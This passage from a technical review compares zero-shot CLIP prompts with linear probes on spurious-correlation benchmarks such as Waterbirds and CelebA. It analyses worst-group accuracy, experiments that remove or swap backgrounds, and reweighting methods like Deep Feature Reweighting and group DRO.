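| | Zaazou and Thomas | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 64.2 | 32.3 | Same |
| COCO gender, 100% correlation | Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.3 | 5.3 | No minority images in training |
| | Zaazou and Thomas | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 64.2 | 9.3 | Same |
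| Living-17 | Zhang and Ré | ResNet-50 | 6.0 | 53.3 | Groups are subclasses |
| | Zhang and Ré | ViT-L/14 | 4.0 | 84.0 | Same |
| CIFAR-10.02 | Zhang and Ré | ResNet-50 | 39.1 | 51.3 | Groups are image sources |
| | Zhang and Ré | ViT-L/14 | 72.0 | 87.5 | Same |

*Worst-group accuracy in percent.*

On Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation, the linear probe beats zero-shot CLIP in eleven of twelve pairs. The pairs are not all independent, since three of the zero-shot figures from Zhu and colleagues match those of Zhang and Ré. The two groups' probe figures for ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, CelebA and Living-17 also match to the decimal. Zhu and colleagues probably reused these figures, so the table omits those rows.

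### What decides the ranking

Waterbirds on land and blond men are about equally rare within their classes, so their rarity does not explain why the ranking flips between Waterbirds and CelebA.

The toy model with one class feature and one spurious feature gives a rough idea of how an ordinary probe should do on such groups. Suppose that a classifier which ignores the spurious attribute gets a share $a$ of every group right. Let $z=\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and let $L$ be the log-odds against the class once the attribute is known. For a waterbird on land, $L=\ln(3498/56)\approx4.1$; for a blond man it is about 3.9. A probe that uses the attribute exactly as much as the training data justify then recognizes a member of the minority group with probability

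$$\Phi\!\left(z-\frac{L}{2z}\right).$$

One can estimate $a$ with the worst-group accuracy that Setlur and colleagues obtained by training with true group labels, 93.2% on Waterbirds and 90.8% on CelebA. The formula then gives 54% for waterbirds on land and 45% for blond men. Their ordinary probe scored 70.7% and 54.8%, so the model's predictions are too low. But it correctly predicts that the probe does worse on blond men than on waterbirds on land, even though blond men are no rarer within their class.

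In Setlur and colleagues' results, zero-shot worst-group accuracy is 18 points higher on CelebA than on Waterbirds, while the probe's is 16 points lower. In Zhang and Ré's results for ViT-L/14, the differences are 36 and 38 points. So about half of the reversal between the two datasets comes from better zero-shot performance and half from worse probes. The better zero-shot performance on CelebA fits Yang and colleagues' finding that CLIP had not learned the link between gender and hair colour. In the Waterbirds prompts, by contrast, the word "waterbird" includes the name of the spurious background.

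On MetaShift, a probe can improve little on zero-shot classification. With ViT-L/14, zero-shot classification reaches 93.2% accuracy on the worst group, while Zhu and colleagues report 93.9% for training with group labels. With ResNet-50, zero-shot classification does better than such training, at 86.2% against 83.2%. An ordinary probe does worse than both, presumably because it learns from its training photographs that cats are usually indoors. The spurious attribute in MetaShift is the background, so the advantage of zero-shot classification is not limited to attributes like gender.

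On BAR, the linear probe scores about 20 points lower than zero-shot CLIP with ResNet-50 but 7 points higher with ViT-L/14. Theory predicts this difference if the larger encoder represents the actions more clearly. Zhu and colleagues could not use group labels to choose when to stop training because BAR has no validation set.

Zaazou and Thomas offer the cleanest evidence on how the rarity of exceptions to the correlation affects the comparison. They changed the training split and kept the encoder and test images fixed, so only the probe's accuracy could change. On Waterbirds, the probe beat zero-shot classification when just 5% of the training images broke the correlation. With CLIP, the probe was 10 points better at 5% and 27 points worse at 0%. With SigLIP 2, it was 16.5 points better at 5% and 29 points worse at 0%.

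The same 5% of exceptions in training was not enough on the COCO gender task, where the probe trailed the prompt by 25 points with CLIP and 32 with SigLIP 2. Even a group-balanced CLIP probe reached only 66.8% there, compared with 91.3% on Waterbirds, so the embedding probably encodes these people's gender much less clearly than bird type. With no exceptions in training, the ordinary CLIP probe averaged 49.6%, with 5.3% on its worst group, close to the 50% and 0% that a classifier using only the background would get.

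A rare group does not hurt a probe if the group's attribute is uncorrelated with the class. Zhang and Ré mark CIFAR-10.02 as unbalanced, with 4,039 images in the largest group and 431 in the smallest, yet the linear probe outperforms zero-shot CLIP by 12 and 16 points. Each class probably draws on the two source collections in similar proportions, so knowing an image's source would not help a probe predict its class.

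Living-17 shows the largest gains from a probe, 47 and 80 points, but these have little to do with context. A text prompt uses one name for every kind of animal in a class, while a probe learns from labelled examples which animals belong together. The zero-shot figures also vary widely between studies. Zhu and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies of 38.0% with ResNet-50 and 48.0% with ViT-L/14, while Zhang and Ré reported 6.0% and 4.0%.

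Zhang and Ré describe the Living-17 training groups as balanced, with 1,009 to 1,076 images each. But they also write that some subclasses contributed only 5% of their images, which does not fit those counts. Results on this dataset are therefore weak evidence about how group balance affects a probe.

### Higher worst-group accuracy with more reliance on background

A classifier can become more accurate on its worst group even as it comes to rely more on the background. Yang and colleagues report zero-shot accuracy for all four Waterbirds groups, so readers can separate the effect of the background from a general preference for one class.

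| Group | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 91.6% | 55.6% |

ResNet-50 has higher worst-group accuracy than the transformer (44.9% versus 34.0%), but its accuracy drops more when the background does not match the bird, by 49 points for landbirds and 33 for waterbirds, compared with 9 and 22 for the transformer. The transformer's main problem is that it predicts "landbird" too often. It misclassifies 44% of waterbirds even when they are on water.

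Adding a constant to the transformer's waterbird score would correct much of this. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, the best constant would bring accuracy on both of the transformer's minority groups to about 67%, compared with only about 52% for ResNet-50 with its own best constant. The transformer, which has the lower worst-group accuracy, would therefore gain more from this correction.

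This calculation treats the background as a shift in the score. If a picture's embedding were the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background, a given background would shift a linear classifier's score by the same amount for every bird. Zaazou and Thomas found some support for this when they compared the embeddings of over 300,000 composite pictures with such sums. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 for transformers of the same size trained without captions. Part of the similarity may only reflect that these models' embeddings of natural images all point in roughly the same direction.

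Training on labelled images can correct a preference for one class, which a fixed prompt cannot do. When Yang and colleagues trained the transformer's projection layers on Waterbirds, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 34.0% to 58.1%. The adjusted average accuracy was 96.8%, or about 153 errors in 4,795 images with the training proportions. About 23 of those errors would be waterbirds on land. Even if the other 130 were all waterbirds on water, accuracy on that group would still be 88%.

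The gap between the two groups of waterbirds was therefore at least 29 points after training, compared with 22 for the zero-shot classifier. By this measure, the trained classifier relied more on the background, although it recognized far more waterbirds on land. For ResNet-50, the same calculation gives a gap of between 39 and 46 points for landbirds, down from 49, so its reliance on the background fell slightly in that case.

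Yang and colleagues got a different result from GradCAM heat maps, which mark the regions of an image that raise a class's score. They measured how well the map for the correct class overlapped with the bird, relative to the map for the wrong class. On the worst group, training raised this measure from 0.551 to 0.680 for the transformer and lowered it from 0.479 to 0.139 for ResNet-50. They caution that such maps may not show exactly what a model attends to. The group accuracies are more direct evidence because they measure how the answers change with the background.

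### Why the zero-shot figures disagree

Sampling error explains little of the spread between studies. Reported zero-shot worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds ranges from 25.7% to 59.4%, while the standard error for a group of 642 Waterbirds test images is about 2 percentage points. For the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, the standard error is under 4 points.

The prompts behind the lowest and highest figures differ only slightly, so wording seems unlikely to account for the whole 34-point gap. Zhang and Ré, who reported the lowest figure, used "This is a picture of a" followed by the class name. Setlur and colleagues, who reported the highest, used a prompt that began "This is the image of a".

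A difference in the encoder is a more likely explanation. Setlur and colleagues cite both OpenAI's models and those of DataComp, a project that trains CLIP models on open data, and they call the encoder ViT-L/14 in one place and ViT-L/16 in another. The exact percentages also suggest that their model made different mistakes from Dai and Joshi's transformer. In the standard test set, each waterbird group has 642 images and each landbird group has 2,255. No whole number of images out of 642 gives Setlur and colleagues' 59.38%, so if they used that test set, their worst group consisted of landbirds. Dai and Joshi's 35.67% equals 229 out of 642, and no count out of 2,255 gives it, so their worst group consisted of waterbirds.

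Zero-shot ResNet-50 results on Waterbirds also vary. Zhu and colleagues measured 54.2%, while Zhang and Ré measured 36.6%. Dai and Joshi got 36.1% with a prompt almost the same as the example Zhu and colleagues give, so small details such as the exact class names may matter.

On CelebA, the choice of prompt can determine whether zero-shot CLIP beats the probe. Zhang and Ré's best template, "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair", gave ViT-L/14 a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 62.1%. Zhu and colleagues got 27.0% zero-shot with the same model, slightly below the probe's 28.3%. With ResNet-50, their zero-shot accuracy was 55.0%, far above the probe's 11.9%.

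Much of the 35-point difference in worst-group accuracy may come from how readily each version labels people blond, with no change in how much CLIP uses gender. Zhang and Ré's zero-shot ViT-L/14 misclassified 28% of all faces. Only about 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, and the model classified at least 62% of them correctly, so mistakes on blond people can make up at most 6 of those 28 points. The remaining errors must be people without blond hair whom it labeled blond. Zhu and colleagues' version had a higher average accuracy, 85.9%, and a much lower worst-group accuracy, as one would expect if it labeled people blond less readily.

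Zero-shot CLIP's lead over the linear probe on CelebA depends partly on how the prompt template was chosen. Zhang and Ré selected theirs by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which favours templates that happen to balance the two answers well. A user without group labels could easily pick a template that does no better than a probe.

### Why the probe figures disagree

Zhang and Ré report a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% for a ResNet-50 probe on Waterbirds. This is the only result at 95% correlation in which zero-shot prompting beats the probe, and it probably reflects poor training. The probe's adjusted average was 93.5%, below the 95.0% that a classifier would get from the background alone. CLIP embeddings encode the background clearly, so a fully trained probe should reach at least 95.0% on data with the training proportions. Stopping training early to help the worst group can lower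 the average, but here the worst group hardly benefited.

Other probes on comparable encoders had higher average and worst-group accuracy. Dai and Joshi's ResNet probe averaged 96.6%, with 61.4% on the worst group. The three probes that Zhu and colleagues added averaged between 95.6% and 96.5%, with worst-group accuracy between 56.8% and 66.5%. Zhang and Ré trained an adapter, a small nonlinear network, on the same ResNet-50 embeddings, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.8%.

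The training settings suggest that the probe was undertrained. Zhang and Ré tried learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and they list the largest for all nine datasets, so an even larger one might have worked better. With 4,795 images in batches of 128, their limit of 100 passes allows about 3,800 steps. Their formula for the probe also uses embeddings without normalizing their length, so if ResNet-50 produces shorter embeddings than ViT-L/14, the same learning rate would train its probe more slowly.

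The number of passes over the training data alone is a poor guide to how far training has gone, since Dai and Joshi used only one. Their probes also did better on CelebA, with worst-group accuracies of 38.9% for the ResNet and 47.2% for the transformer, against Zhang and Ré's 11.9% and 28.3%. These results suggest that zero-shot CLIP's lead on CelebA would shrink with a better-trained probe, although Dai and Joshi give no zero-shot result of their own for that dataset. Both of their probes still scored below the zero-shot results of Zhang and Ré and of Setlur and colleagues.

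Ordinary probes also learn the class imbalance. When an image supports both answers equally, a well-fitted probe gives "landbird" a probability of 77% in Waterbirds and "not blond" a probability of 85% in CelebA. The penalty on the weights, the length of training and whether the probe has a constant term all affect how strongly it learns this preference. Weighting the two classes equally would remove the preference without any group labels.

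Zhang and Ré, Yang and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues all used group labels to select models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which raises the probe figures. In most of the table, then, probes that score below zero-shot CLIP do so despite this advantage. A probe tuned for average accuracy would likely have lower worst-group accuracy than the figures reported here.

### Differences in what the studies measured

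For their "ERM" rows, Yang and colleagues froze the two encoders and trained only the projection layers, the final maps into the shared space, rather than a separate linear probe. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, by You, Min and colleagues, likewise trains only CLIP's projection head and calls the result ERM-tuned. In its two-dimensional plots of Waterbirds, the embeddings separate by background more than by bird, both before and after this training.

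The two methods are closer than they sound. Let $h$ be the image features before projection, $P$ the projection matrix and $w_1$, $w_2$ the text embeddings of the two classes. If the classifier still compares images with text, its decision depends on the sign of

$$(w_1-w_2)^\top P\,h,$$

which is linear in $h$. Tuning $P$ therefore also produces a linear classifier, but training starts from the zero-shot solution and early stopping may keep it nearby. It also uses features from before the projection, unlike Zhang and Ré's probes. Yang and colleagues' rows show what light training does to zero-shot CLIP, and they are weaker evidence about a probe trained from scratch.

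Setlur and colleagues describe their CelebA task as predicting gender, with hair colour as the spurious attribute, but they almost certainly used the usual task, which is predicting hair colour with gender as the spurious attribute. One row of their table repeats Zhang and Ré's published results for hair colour, 84.6% for the worst group and 90.4% on average. Their prompts also predicted the attribute they call spurious with 99.2% accuracy, while the best average accuracy for the label was 95.0%, from the ordinary probe. This fits the usual task because gender as CelebA annotates it is easier to recognize than blond hair.

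The papers also weight the test groups differently when they compute averages. Using the group accuracies from Yang and colleagues, the adjusted average is 90.8% for zero-shot ResNet-50 and 88.5% for the transformer. If every test image counts equally, the averages are 70.5% and 83.7%, so the transformer scores higher. Zaazou and Thomas use equally sized test groups, which is why their zero-shot average of 74.5% is lower than the figures near 90% in other papers. Zhang and Ré must have used an adjusted average. They report 7.9% accuracy on one group, and even if that group were the smallest in the test set, a plain average could not exceed 89.8%. The choice of weighting does not affect the worst-group figures in the table.

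Some of the landscape photographs in Waterbirds might already contain birds, so a picture could show two birds but have only one label. This could lower every classifier's accuracy, but it would not explain why results differ between studies that use the same encoder and the standard test set, since they all classify the same pictures.

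## Experiments that change or remove the background

A gap between groups is only indirect evidence that a classifier relies on the background. A more direct test is to change the background, leave the object alone and measure how the classifier's answers change. Most of these experiments tested only zero-shot CLIP. The few that also tested a linear probe suggest that the background causes most of the probe's weakness on Waterbirds, but only part of the weakness of zero-shot CLIP.

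### Erasing the background

Dai and Joshi used bird masks to erase the backgrounds of the Waterbirds pictures, and ran zero-shot CLIP before and after. Erasing the background raised accuracy for both minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. It lowered accuracy for waterbirds on water with all three encoders, and made little difference for landbirds on land.

The drop in accuracy for waterbirds on water matters as much as the gains. Without backgrounds, the two groups of waterbirds differ only in which birds they contain, so their accuracies should be similar and fall between the old values. With the same prompts and the original pictures, ViT-L/14 recognized 35.7% of waterbirds on land and 64.6% of those on water. It should therefore still miss more than a third of waterbirds without the background. Those errors must come from the prompts or from how the encoder represents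 the birds.

The linear probe's worst-group accuracy was much higher on erased pictures than on the originals, rising from 72.3% to 91.1% with the transformer and from 61.4% to 87.2% with the ResNet. Average accuracy hardly changed. The robustness gap therefore shrank by about three quarters, from 25.6 to 6.6 points with the transformer and from 35.3 to 9.0 with the ResNet.

Dai and Joshi do not say whether they retrained the probe on the erased images. If the probe kept its original weights, the gains measure how much those weights relied on the background. If they retrained it, the training images no longer contained the correlation, and the gains mainly show that the birds can be classified well from the embedding. Either way, the erased background may still affect predictions, because CLIP's pretraining data contained few cut-out birds on blank backgrounds and the blank area may itself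 favour one class.

### Subtracting the background from the embedding

A second experiment by Dai and Joshi avoids the question about retraining, because the probe keeps the weights it learned in ordinary training. They embedded one or more background photographs, made those embeddings the columns of a matrix $B$, and removed from each test embedding $v$ the part that lies in their span:

$$v_\perp=\big(I-B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top\big)\,v.$$

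With a single background embedding $b$ of length one, this reduces to $v-(b\cdot v)\,b$. The operation removes the entire component of $v$ along $b$, including any part that represents the bird.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent, after removing one background embedding.

| Embedding removed | Zero-shot, ViT | Probe, ViT | Zero-shot, ResNet | Probe, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
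| None | 35.7 | 72.3 | 36.1 | 61.4 |
| Random photograph from Places | 42.7 | 70.1 | 48.3 | 61.8 |
| Random photograph of the right type, land or water | 54.8 | 81.9 | 66.8 | 73.5 |
| The exact background of the test image | 55.5 | 88.2 | 75.2 | 79.3 |

Removing the exact background raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 16 points with the transformer and 18 with the ResNet. Using a random place photograph instead made almost no difference to the probe, so the gains depend on removing the right kind of scene. These results show that the weights from ordinary training rely on the background. The gains from removing the exact background are upper limits for the method, since in practice nobody has a photograph of each picture's empty background.

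Zero-shot CLIP also improved, but with the transformer its worst-group accuracy was still only 55.5%, 33 points below the probe's. With the ResNet the gap was just 4 points. This fits the group accuracies that Yang and colleagues reported for the same two encoders. In their results, the transformer's main error was classifying too many birds as landbirds, which removing the background cannot correct, while the ResNet's errors came mainly from the background.

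The projection can also be viewed as a change to the classifier. Write $P$ for the matrix in brackets. Because $P$ is symmetric,

$$w\cdot(Pv)=(Pw)\cdot v,$$

so projecting every image with the same $B$ gives the same answers as a linear probe with weights $Pw$ on the original embeddings. Removing 20 random nature photographs, without using the type of each test image's background, raised the transformer probe's worst-group accuracy to 82.4%, while its average fell from 97.8% to 95.0%. If the same 20 photographs served for all images, a linear probe with 82.4% worst-group accuracy was available all along, and ordinary training did not select it. The ResNet probe gained only 1.4 points from this treatment and lost more than 6 on average.

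A similar experiment on CelebA shows why controls are necessary. Dai and Joshi removed the embedding of a photograph of a bald celebrity of the same gender as the person in the test picture, and the transformer probe's worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 83.9%. But it also rose to 58.9% when they removed the embedding of a bird picture, and to 61.7% when they removed the embedding of a meaningless string of letters and digits. So 12 to 14 points of the gain were unrelated to gender. One likely reason is that CLIP's embeddings share a common direction, and removing any vector that contains some of it shifts all images' scores by a similar amount. This would act like a change in the probe's constant term and make it predict "blond" more often. Average accuracy with the bald photographs fell from 94.8% to 87.6%, as expected from such a shift.

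The background directions can also come from the embeddings themselves. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) factor a matrix of image embeddings into orthogonal directions and rotate these so that each image loads strongly on only a few. They label each direction by its top images or best-matching descriptions. Removing the directions that represented backgrounds increased worst-group accuracy by 22.6% on a standard spurious-correlation dataset. Dropping orthogonal directions is the same kind of projection, but the choice of which to drop depends on how well the labels describe them.

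### Scenes as sums of objects and backgrounds

Subtraction can work cleanly only if the background contributes to the embedding separately from the object. The composites of Zaazou and Thomas, whose embeddings lay close to such sums, were objects from COCO pasted onto scenes from Places. With $v_a$ for the embedding of the object alone, $v_b$ for the empty scene and $v_{ab}$ for the composite, all of length one, the similarity is

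$$S=\frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}.$$

SigLIP 2 averaged 0.91 and CLIP averaged 0.82, while DINOv2, which was pretrained on images alone, averaged 0.66. Larger transformers gave almost the same values.

If the sum were exact, a lake would add the same amount to every bird's waterbird score, so a linear classifier could not limit its use of the lake to images where the bird is hard to see. But it could ignore the difference between lakes and forests if its weights were orthogonal to that difference. A probe can learn such weights from suitable training data, whereas in zero-shot classification the wording of the prompt fixes the weights.

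The measured scores support this picture only roughly. At a cosine of 0.82, the part of CLIP's embedding that the sum leaves out is 0.57 times as long as the whole embedding. An image's cosines with two class prompts often differ by only a few hundredths, so the omitted part could change many answers. Much of the similarity could also come from the direction that all images share. If any two images had a cosine of $c$, one image would score $2c/\sqrt{2+2c}$ against the sum of two unrelated images, which is 0.58 for $c=0.5$ and 0.82 for $c=0.77$.

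Zaazou and Thomas also averaged the embeddings of one object over many random backgrounds. As the number of backgrounds grew, the average moved closer to the text embedding of the object's name and farther from those of scene names. A shared direction alone does not easily explain this. The result shows that the object's contribution remains after averaging, but not that each image's embedding is a simple sum of object and scene contributions, because effects specific to one pairing of object and scene would also average out.

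They then trained the image encoder to output each bird's average embedding regardless of background. They froze the new encoder and compared prompts and ordinary probes as before. The CLIP probe's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 61.6% to 92.1% with the usual 95% correlation, and from 24.5% to 91.8% when the training set had no exceptions to the correlation. The prompts' worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 72.1%.

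The probe's training method stayed the same, so its earlier failure depended on background information in the encoder's features. But the new encoder's training also included birds and scenes from the datasets used to build Waterbirds. A control encoder, trained on the same composites to classify the birds, gave probe accuracies of 82.7% and 71.4%. Varied backgrounds in training therefore account for much of the improvement, regardless of the training objective. Prompts improved less, which again leaves errors that the background does not explain, although the retraining may also have disrupted the match between images and text.

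### Prompts and empty scenes

Zero-shot CLIP may make some errors because a prompt's embedding also contains the usual setting of the class. To check this, Dai and Joshi compared "a photo of a camel" and "a photo of a cow" with pictures of deserts and pastures that contained neither animal, using more than 1,000 pictures per category. The camel prompt matched the deserts, and the cow prompt matched the pastures. Prompts for polar bears and pandas likewise matched glaciers and bamboo forests, respectively. In the reverse test, prompts naming a landscape matched pictures of the animal that usually lives there. They saw no comparable difference when they compared "a photo of a dog" with forests and deserts.

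An image of an empty desert contains only background, so the difference between a zero-shot classifier's scores for "camel" and "cow" directly measures how much closer that background is to one prompt than to the other. The test can't show which encoder the association comes from, because the cosine would be the same whether the text encoder places "camel" near deserts or the image encoder places deserts near camels. Empty scenes would work equally well as inputs to a probe trained on camels and cows, and would show whether training had weakened or strengthened the association.

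Dai and Joshi also asked whether any prompt could reproduce the weights of a good probe. They built a search procedure that adjusts the text encoder's input until the output approaches a target vector. The search recovered known phrases from their embeddings in about four fifths of 4,537 trials. When the target was the landbird weight vector of a group-balanced probe, it returned strings such as "tman photo hyuk landbird".

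The failure is weaker evidence against prompts than it seems. Adding the same vector to both of a probe's weight vectors doesn't change its predictions, so the landbird weight vector alone is partly arbitrary, and we have no reason to expect it to lie near the embedding of a sentence. A fairer target would be the difference between the embeddings of two prompts.

### Attention maps

The heat maps of Yang and colleagues leave the picture unchanged. Their map score starts from the overlap between a class's map and a box around the bird. Let $m_p$ be the map's value at position $p$ in the image, and let $b_p$ be 1 inside the box and 0 outside it. The overlap is

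$$O=\frac{\sum_p\min(m_p,b_p)}{\sum_p\max(m_p,b_p)}.$$

With two classes, the score for an image of class $y$ is

$$\frac{O_y}{O_y+O_{y'}},$$

where $O_y$ is the overlap for the correct class's map and $O_{y'}$ the overlap for the wrong class's. A score of 0.5 means that both maps overlap the bird equally.

Training ResNet-50's projection layers raised worst-group accuracy but sharply lowered the map score for landbirds on water, the worst group. The scores for all four groups suggest that the gain in accuracy did not come from greater reliance on the background, although these two results alone would give that impression.

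| Group | Zero-shot | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.471 | 0.187 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.479 | 0.139 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.541 | 0.920 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.537 | 0.919 |

After training, the "waterbird" map covers the bird in every group. For landbirds on water, it overlaps the bird roughly six times as much as the "landbird" map does. A two-class classifier can produce such maps without using the background if its score depends on waterbird features of the bird and it outputs "landbird" when those features are weak.

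The map scores also barely change with the background. Before training, landbirds scored 0.471 on land and 0.479 on water, although zero-shot accuracy was 49 points lower on water. The scores therefore cannot measure how much a classifier relies on the background, but they may still roughly indicate where in the picture the evidence for each class lies.

Yang and colleagues trained the projection layers on two pairs of ImageNet classes, with opposite results. Training to tell baby pacifiers from water bottles raised accuracy on pacifiers without a baby from 30.8% to 96.2%, and the map score for that group from 0.380 to 0.454. Training to tell can openers, which often appear with cans, from letter openers lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 68.0% and the map score from 0.464 to 0.295. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the accuracy difference for can openers amounts to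 an image or two.

### Removing parts of the encoder or the image

A vision transformer's embedding is the sum of the outputs of many internal components, so researchers can remove some contributions and keep the rest. Most of these components are attention heads, which combine information from different patches of the image. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) scored each component by how closely its output followed the whole embedding along directions for words such as "sea", "beach" and "forest". They picked the ten components most specific to location and replaced each one's contribution with its average over the Waterbirds images. The encoder was a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, and the method needed no training on the bird task.

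| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 53.4% | 74.4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 92.0% | 81.4% |

Accuracy fell in the majority groups, as expected if those components had been supplying helpful background cues. Before the ablation, accuracy for each kind of bird was about 41 points lower on unmatched backgrounds than on matched ones. Afterward, the gap was 11 points for landbirds and 7 for waterbirds. Balasubramanian and colleagues also rebuilt Waterbirds without scenes that already contained birds, so birds in the background do not explain the results.

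These accuracies allow a rough check of whether the background shifts all birds' scores equally. If scores within each group follow a normal distribution, the original accuracies imply nearly equal shifts of 1.5 standard deviations for landbirds and 1.4 for waterbirds. The ablation reduces these shifts to 0.4 and 0.2. The shifts are less equal in the transformer results of Yang and colleagues, at about 1.2 for landbirds and 0.6 for waterbirds. Landbird scores may vary less in that encoder, which would make the same shift larger when measured in standard deviations.

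A probe could use the ablated embedding just as a prompt does. If the probe's weights stayed fixed, the change in its score would show how much of the score came from those ten components. Retraining the probe would test something different, because some background information evidently remains and ordinary training on correlated data could put more weight on it. The method also counts only each component's direct contribution to the embedding, not its effect through later layers.

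Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, automatically grouped the patches of each image and compared the groups with a general prompt such as "a photo of a bird". On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, background patches matched the prompt better than object patches did. But much of this result follows from how they defined the object. On datasets where they expected a spurious background, they defined it as the group of patches that matched the prompt less well.

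Their other results are more informative because they measure changes in accuracy. Keeping only the half of the patches that best matched the text cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 50.8% to 18.5%. This test does not use the disputed definition, and it suggests that the best-matching patches often miss the bird. Blanking out the supposed background raised worst-group accuracy to 66.5%, which would be unlikely if the method had usually blanked out the bird. On UrbanCars, blanking out the supposed background raised worst-group accuracy from 22.8% to 39.3%.

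Masking can also lower accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the missing background. On CelebA it lowered worst-group accuracy from 79.6% to 65.2%. In a separate run, Zawish and Davy replaced the black fill with a grayscale version of the masked region, and the result rose from 17% below the unmasked baseline to 6% above it in relative terms. Grayscale keeps the shapes in the region, so the improvement could come from the restored information or from a more natural picture. On ImageNet-9, a benchmark with altered backgrounds, masking combined with dropping half the patches reduced worst-group accuracy from 87.5% to 26.3%. A drop after masking is therefore poor evidence that a classifier relied on the background. These experiments all used prompts, but the unnatural fill could also reduce the accuracy of a probe trained on ordinary photographs.

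### Prediction margins and swapped backgrounds

The background can affect a classifier's confidence even when it does not change the answer. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied zero-shot classifiers that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. Their measures of confidence included the margin, which is the difference between the two highest class scores, and the highest score alone. They set each threshold so that the classifier answered about 80% of the images, then compared this overall share with the lowest share answered in any group.

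With the margin, that group was 13 to 22 points below the overall share on Waterbirds, depending on the encoder. Using the highest score instead reduced the shortfall to 4 to 6 points but raised the error rate among answered images by 1.5 to 2.3 points. Sahoo and colleagues split the scores into the average of the top two and the difference between them, and found that the difference carried more information about the group. For a linear classifier with two classes, a new background that moves the embedding by $\delta$ changes the difference by $(w_1-w_2)\cdot\delta$, which can change the answer, and the average by $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)\cdot\delta$, which cannot.

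Groups could still differ in confidence because some contain birds that are harder to classify, so Sahoo and colleagues also placed each bird on several backgrounds. They compared swaps between land and water with swaps between two backgrounds of the same type, to control for the effect of changing the picture at all. The swaps confirmed that the background changes the margin. On NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 categories in six contexts, the highest score no longer gave a clear advantage, and it raised the error rate in the worst context by 5 to 7 points.

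Swapping backgrounds avoids the blank areas that erasing creates and, unlike comparing groups, keeps the bird the same. Sahoo and colleagues tested only prompts. To compare prompts fairly with a probe, one would have to divide the change in each classifier's margin by the typical difference between its scores for waterbirds and landbirds. Margins need this scaling because multiplying all of a probe's weights by ten makes its margins ten times larger without changing its predictions.

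## Probes trained on balanced or reweighted groups

An ordinary probe relies on the background because the background helps it classify its training images. In the toy model, the probe's weight on the background falls to zero when bird and background match in only half of those images. Balancing the groups should therefore remove much of this reliance, even with the same encoder and a linear classifier. Experiments on CLIP support this prediction, and several methods achieve nearly the same result without human group labels.

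### Deep Feature Reweighting

The best-known recipe is Deep Feature Reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues developed for networks trained on the task itself:

1. Train a network on the full training set in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Build a balanced dataset by keeping every image from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
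4. Fit a logistic regression to the embeddings of these images, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

The penalty in step 4 sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps when the balanced dataset is small compared with the number of features. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

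With CLIP, pretraining replaces the first step. This also changes which images are suitable for step 3. Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results from held-out images than from the network's own training images, presumably because the network had already fitted its training images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that retraining on held-out images can help the worst group even when those images are as imbalanced as the training set. These findings may not apply to a frozen CLIP encoder, because it has not learned the labels of the task's training images.

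Balancing the Waterbirds training set by discarding images leaves out 95% of the data, because the smallest group has only 56 images and a balanced subset of the four groups therefore has 224. The alternative is to keep every image and weight it by the inverse of its group's size, so that a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Dai and Joshi describe their version of the method as this kind of upweighting.

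### Group DRO

Equal weights are not always the best weights, since some groups are harder to classify than others. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. With $n_g$ training images in group $g$ and $\ell$ for the loss on one image, Sagawa and colleagues define it as

$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(W;x_i,y_i).$$

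Suppose a probe has an average loss of 0.02 on landbirds on land, 0.05 on waterbirds on water, 0.9 on landbirds on water and 1.2 on waterbirds on land. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images, which is 0.07 because the minority groups are small. Group DRO instead minimizes the largest of the four group losses, which is 1.2 here.

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it draws an example from some group, multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the classifier to reduce that loss, with a step proportional to $q_g$. Groups with high losses thus gain influence over the classifier until their losses fall.

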